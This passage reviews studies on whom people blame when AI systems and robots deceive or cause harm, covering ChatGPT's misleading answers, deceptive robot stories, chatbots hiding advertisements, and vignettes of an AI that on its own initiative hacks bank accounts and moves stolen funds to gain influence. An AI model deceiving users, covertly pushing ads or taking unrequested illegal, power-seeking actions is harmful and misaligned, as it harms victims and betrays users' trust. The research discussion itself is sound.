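The paper does not state what total these percentages are based on. All five correspond to whole numbers of people out of the 195 the researchers recruited, but none does out of the 162 whose answers they kept for analysis. So 30.77 per cent probably means 60 of the 195 people, including some from the pilot phase. The percentages add up to slightly more than 100, so some explanations must have fallen into more than one category.

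The 31 per cent category covers answers about users as well as developers, so it doesn't measure how many people look to the developer. One participant in it wanted creators to make good tools and users not to misuse them. The largest category may also include people who had developers in mind. A participant who wrote that a chatbot "only does what it is coded to do" counted as talking about the code, but may have been thinking of the people who wrote it. The question was about control and responsibility, so the answers also don't show whether people thought the humans behind a chatbot had selfish motives.

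Zhan and colleagues surveyed British and American users who had noticed misleading answers from ChatGPT and asked who was responsible for them. About half (50.45 per cent) held the designers or creators responsible, 21 per cent ChatGPT itself and 10 per cent its users. The rest may have chosen the company, which was apparently another option. People who said they received misleading answers very often were more likely to hold the designers responsible, while those who rarely received them leaned towards the company.

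In January and February 2024 the team interviewed 12 of these people. Nine stressed that ChatGPT does not deceive anyone intentionally, because it lacks consciousness. One said it hadn't lied to him and that he took its errors as "incompetence". Participants could hold more than one party responsible. Eight named the developers (by which Zhan and colleagues mean the engineers), five the company and four the users.

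Only one person held ChatGPT responsible. He said he dealt directly with it and got his information from it, and he did not consider who else might be involved. This is very close to what Reeves and Nass meant by responding to the nearest source. Zhan and colleagues describe him as holding ChatGPT solely responsible, but they also list him among the eight who named the developers, so he may have held the developers responsible too.

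The five who named the company came closest to talking about motives. They emphasised its financial interest in ChatGPT, and one thought that the company decides what ChatGPT says while the engineers have no control over it. However, they mentioned the financial interest as a reason to hold the company to account, as one would a shop for what it sells, which doesn't imply that they thought the company wanted ChatGPT to mislead people.

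### Three deceptive robots

The participants in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* each read one of three stories. In one, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her husband will be home soon, although he died about three years earlier. In another, a cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a holiday rental. In the third, a robot in a home goods shop complains that carrying a couch will make it sore, although it has no feelings. Participants judged the robot and then explained whether they thought anyone else in the story had behaved deceptively.

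| | Care robot | Filming robot | Complaining robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 169 | 161 | 166 |
| Named nobody else | 132 | 32 | 123 |
| Named a programmer or developer | 36 | 16 | 21 |
| Named an owner, manager or employer | – | 111 | 4 |

The study's results don't show that people usually blame developers for deceptions they find unacceptable, although developers are among the third parties people usually blame according to a press release about the study, *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* Only 73 participants, or about 15 per cent, named a programmer or developer. These answers were most common for the story about the care robot, whose lie participants approved of on average. Participants disapproved most strongly of the filming robot, but in that story they mainly named the owner or manager of the property.

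The owner is an obvious suspect because he could use the recordings to protect the house or spy on his guests. It is harder to see what a manufacturer would gain from them. People may therefore look for a human who benefits from the deception, whether or not that person built the machine. No such person stands out in the other two stories. The care robot's lie mostly benefits the patient, and it isn't clear that anyone benefits much when a robot complains about a couch.

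The question about others covered who had deceived, not motives, but some participants mentioned purposes when asked "How would you justify what the robot did?" For the couch story, 44 people said that the robot wanted to bond with its colleagues or fit in, which places the purpose in the robot. Its programming, or the view that a robot can't deceive, came up in 46 answers. One person who read about the filming robot thought that it was recording for the owner, who would want to know that the house was clean.

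These answers show that people can attribute a purpose to a machine or to the person it works for, depending on the story. They are weaker evidence of what people believe, because participants had to come up with a justification. Also, the story about the couch had already told them that the robot talked to workers "to foster relationships with them".

### An AI that hacks bank accounts

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments with British and American adults. Most of the experiments were about a widely used AI that hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. Participants separately rated, from 0 to 100, how far each party had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party. Each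 party had its own scale, so a participant could give all of them 100.

In the first experiment, 50 people read about Henry Brown, an ordinary user who asks the AI to "generate money quickly". The AI considers various options and decides by itself that hacking the bank is the best one. Participants rated the AI much higher than Henry as a cause (80.4 compared with 42.2) and for blame (78.4 compared with 45). Of their explanations for these ratings, 26 per cent mentioned intention or foresight and 20 per cent mentioned autonomy.

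About 160 people took part in the second experiment, which had three versions of the story. One repeated the harmless request. In another, Henry tells the AI to get the money by breaking into the bank's accounts. In the third, he only mentions that he needs money for a political campaign. The AI then concludes that money would increase its influence and moves the stolen funds to accounts it controls.

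| | AI, cause | Henry, cause | AI, blame | Henry, blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hack | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Henry asks only for money | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI seeks power | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

When Henry ordered the AI to carry out the hack, participants considered him more of a cause than the AI. Carro and Lagnado compare this with an earlier study by Cheung and colleagues, in which one human told another to do something harmful. People in that study generally saw the person who carried out the act as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that their own participants thought the AI was less able than a person to refuse an order.

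The comparison between the other two versions is more relevant to self-interest. In one, the AI steals to gain influence for itself, and in the other, it steals to fulfill a user's request for money. People rated the two almost the same for both blame and cause, although we might expect them to blame the AI more when its motive is selfish.

With just over 50 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The selfish motive could have raised the AI's cause rating by up to about 8 points and its blame rating by up to about 11. The description of the motive was also rather abstract. Participants read that the AI had come to regard influence as valuable, and some may not have recognised this as selfishness.

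We also can't conclude that people ignore what an AI wants, because Carro and Lagnado didn't ask participants what they thought the AI was trying to achieve. Some may have assumed that an AI which robs a bank on its own initiative must have a motive of its own, whatever the text said about Henry's request. Others may have thought that neither AI wanted anything, which would fit the earlier finding that people see little self-interest in machines. Either assumption would make the two ratings similar.

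Participants' ratings of Henry are puzzling. When the AI was seeking power, he had only talked about his plans and asked for nothing, but participants blamed him as much as when he asked for quick money. They may have suspected that he had hinted at what he wanted. People who weren't sure what to think of him may also have left their answer near the middle of the scale, in which case a rating of 49 doesn't mean much.

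### A human and an AI in the same role

In the third experiment, 160 new participants read stories with the roles reversed. The AI now tells Henry to get money, and Henry hacks the bank. In one version the AI orders the hack, and in the other it asks only for money and Henry chooses the method. Carro and Lagnado compared the ratings with those from the second experiment. These are the average blame ratings for a human and an AI in each role:

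| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Carries out the hack on orders | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Asks only for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chooses to hack | 93.9 | 73.8 |

Participants blamed the human more in every role, by 20 to 40 points, and also rated the human as more of a cause. Stuart and Kneer's results for pollution that made people ill agree with this, but Kneer found that people blamed robot and human receptionists equally. Carro and Lagnado also cite conflicting results. People blamed the system more than the human in studies of self-driving cars, and judged the two about equally in a healthcare study.

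The reversed stories also gave the AI an odd selfish motive, which was to get money for its own political campaign. An AI that ordered a bank robbery to fund its campaign received a blame rating of 57.3, about 30 points less than Henry received for ordering the same crime for his. The gap could mean that people hesitate to blame an AI even when the story gives it a selfish motive. But an AI that runs for office is hard to take seriously, and participants who found the idea silly had little reason to blame the AI.

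### What changed when the story included a developer

The fourth experiment added the company that had built the AI. In the version where Henry orders the hack, the developer had found in safety tests that the AI could work out ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the version where he asks only for money and leaves the AI unsupervised while he goes shopping, the developer had not tested the AI well enough to discover the danger. Carro and Lagnado analysed the answers of 159 people.

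| | Cause, hack ordered | Blame, hack ordered | Cause, only money requested | Blame, only money requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | 85.7 | 87.5 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| AI | 54.3 | 49.2 | 73.3 | 68.5 |
| Developer | 77.9 | 77.8 | 81.8 | 82.2 |

Participants rated the developer near the top in both versions, even though the developer was further from the crime than anyone else and never intended it. When Henry ordered the hack, they considered the developer almost as much of a cause as him. When the AI chose the method, they rated the developer slightly higher than the AI as a cause and clearly higher for blame.

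Only one version of the story gives the developer a selfish motive, which is to beat its competitors. That developer also knew about the danger, yet participants did not blame it more than the developer that had merely failed to test properly. That version also had a criminal user, who may have drawn some of the blame, so we can't isolate the effect of the motive. Still, the result is another reason not to treat blame as a measure of perceived selfishness, since people can blame a company heavily for carelessness.

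Some writers fear a *responsibility gap*, in which an AI acts so independently that the people who use it can no longer be held responsible. Carro and Lagnado take the developer's high ratings as evidence that ordinary people see no such gap. However, the developer in their study had either ignored a test result or neglected the tests, so participants could blame an obvious human failing. A stronger test would involve a company that had tested its AI carefully and still failed to foresee the crime.

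From a comparison with the second experiment, Carro and Lagnado also conclude that the developer's presence reduced the ratings of the user but not those of the AI. When Henry asked only for money, his cause rating was 50.9 without a developer and 38.1 with one, a statistically significant drop. The AI's fell from 79.5 to 73.3, which was not significant. When Henry ordered the hack, adding the developer did not significantly change the cause or blame ratings of Henry or the AI.

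This conclusion goes further than the data support. The user's rating fell by 12.8 points and the AI's by 6.2, but the difference between these falls was not significant, according to the paper's analysis. The comparison is also flawed because the story in the second experiment said that Henry wanted money for a political campaign, and the story with the developer left this out. The first experiment's story left it out too, so it is a better match. Compared with that experiment, the user's cause rating fell by 4.1 points and the AI's by 7.1, while the user's blame rating fell by 8.6 points and the AI's by 9.9. In this comparison, adding the developer did not lower the user's ratings more than the AI's.

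Participants saw Henry as less essential when the story included a developer. They rated the likelihood that the losses would have happened without him at 57 out of 100, compared with 38 in the first experiment. They may have reasoned that if a company releases an AI that robs banks when asked for money, someone other than Henry would soon make the same request.

Adding a nonhuman party can also affect the ratings. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that plans the hack and a tool that carries it out. When Henry asked only for money, his cause rating was now just 25.0, compared with 68.7 for the language model and 78.4 for the tool. The story had no other person in it, so participants can't have shifted responsibility from Henry to a more powerful human. Perhaps his vague request seemed less important after a more detailed account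 of what the machine did.

### Why the ratings do not add up to a fixed total

Participants assigned responsibility to the developer without taking an equal amount away from the AI and the user. In the first experiment, the cause ratings of the AI and the user, Henry, added up to 122.6. After Carro and Lagnado added the developer, the three ratings added up to 193.1. The developer received 81.8 points, while the AI and Henry together lost only 11.2.

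This is reasonable, because an event can have several necessary causes. The bank would have kept its money if the developer had not released the AI, or if the AI had chosen a legal way to earn money. Similarly, when one person plans a burglary and another breaks the window, we don't usually think each is only half as guilty as a burglar who works alone.

People can attribute motives to both a chatbot and its developer, using the developer's motive to explain the chatbot's. A shop assistant may push an extended warranty because he wants his commission, and the shop pays the commission because it wants to sell warranties. Similarly, a user might say that a chatbot is trying to keep her as a subscriber because the company trained it to.

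People's view of a company can even increase the motive they see in its machine. In the hiring experiments by Bigman and colleagues, participants saw more prejudice in an algorithm if its maker was known for treating women badly. This suggests that people don't divide a fixed amount of motive between the two, because a sexist company would then have made the algorithm seem less prejudiced.

A survey that allows only one answer can still make it look as if people hold either the developer or the chatbot responsible, but not both. If 100 people all rated a developer's responsibility for a false statement at 80 out of 100 and the chatbot's at 70, all 100 would choose the developer when asked to pick one responsible party, and the chatbot would appear to bear no responsibility. The survey by Zhan and colleagues may have had this problem. The 21 per cent who chose ChatGPT could be the only people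 who held it responsible at all, or many of those who chose the designers could have held it partly responsible too.

However, people sometimes shift responsibility from one party to another. Carro and Lagnado mention a 2024 study by Joo in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. Participants in the fifth hacking experiment also rated Henry lower when the AI had two components. The separate scales show that people can give one party more responsibility without giving another less, and researchers can use them to find out when people shift it.

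Real disputes can involve both the system and the company. Carro and Lagnado describe two American families whose teenage sons died by suicide after forming intense attachments to chatbots. The families blamed the chatbots and sued the companies that made them. A chatbot can't pay damages, so a lawsuit has to name a company or a person, regardless of where the family thinks the fault began. The choice of defendant therefore doesn't show whose motives a family had in mind.

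### Advertisements inside a chatbot's answers

Advertising should be a good test of where people place motives, because the developer has an obvious financial interest in what the chatbot recommends. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that hid advertisements in its answers. A language model first identified the topic of the conversation and guessed the user's interests and personality from earlier messages. The system then randomly picked one of ten products linked to that topic, and the chatbot worked it into the reply. For example, someone who asked for help with a trip to Seoul could receive travel advice that favoured a particular brand.

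In the experiment, 179 participants used a version of the chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements. About half of the people given the labelled version didn't notice any advertising. Participants found answers with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than answers without any. Once they learned what the chatbot was doing, they called the practice manipulative, deceptive and predatory.

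It isn't clear whether the participants were accusing the chatbot or the company behind it. Some of their objections concerned the use of conversation history to target people, which sounds like a complaint about a company. Another was that a language model presents itself as an assistant, which could be a complaint about the chatbot, much as we might resent a friend who turned out to be earning a commission. "Manipulative" can describe a business model as well as a chatbot, and a participant who used the word may not have thought about the difference.

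Participants' behavior is more informative. Several asked the chatbot itself about the advertisements, how it targeted them or how it made money. Some also tried to change their privacy settings by typing a request into the chat, although there was a label they could click. They seem to have treated the chatbot as the one to talk to even about the business behind it, as Sundar and Nass would probably have predicted. This doesn't mean they thought the chatbot was keeping the money, since people can complain to a waiter about prices they know the waiter didn't set.

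Later experiments on persuasion by chatbots also leave open whether people place motives in the system or in its developer. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people who noticed a bias towards sponsored books could have attributed it to the chatbot, the shop or the publisher. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told some participants that a chatbot had instructions to change their political opinions. Their questions about persuasion and manipulation were about what the chatbot had tried to do, not about the intentions of whoever gave the instructions.

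A researcher could learn more by asking whether the chatbot in the hotel example would still have recommended the expensive hotel if its developer had earned nothing from the booking. People who place the motive in the developer should say no. Those who say yes might think that the chatbot has its own reasons to favour the hotel, or just that it gave an honest opinion. The researcher would therefore also have to ask whether they thought the chatbot was trying to find the best hotel for the traveller.
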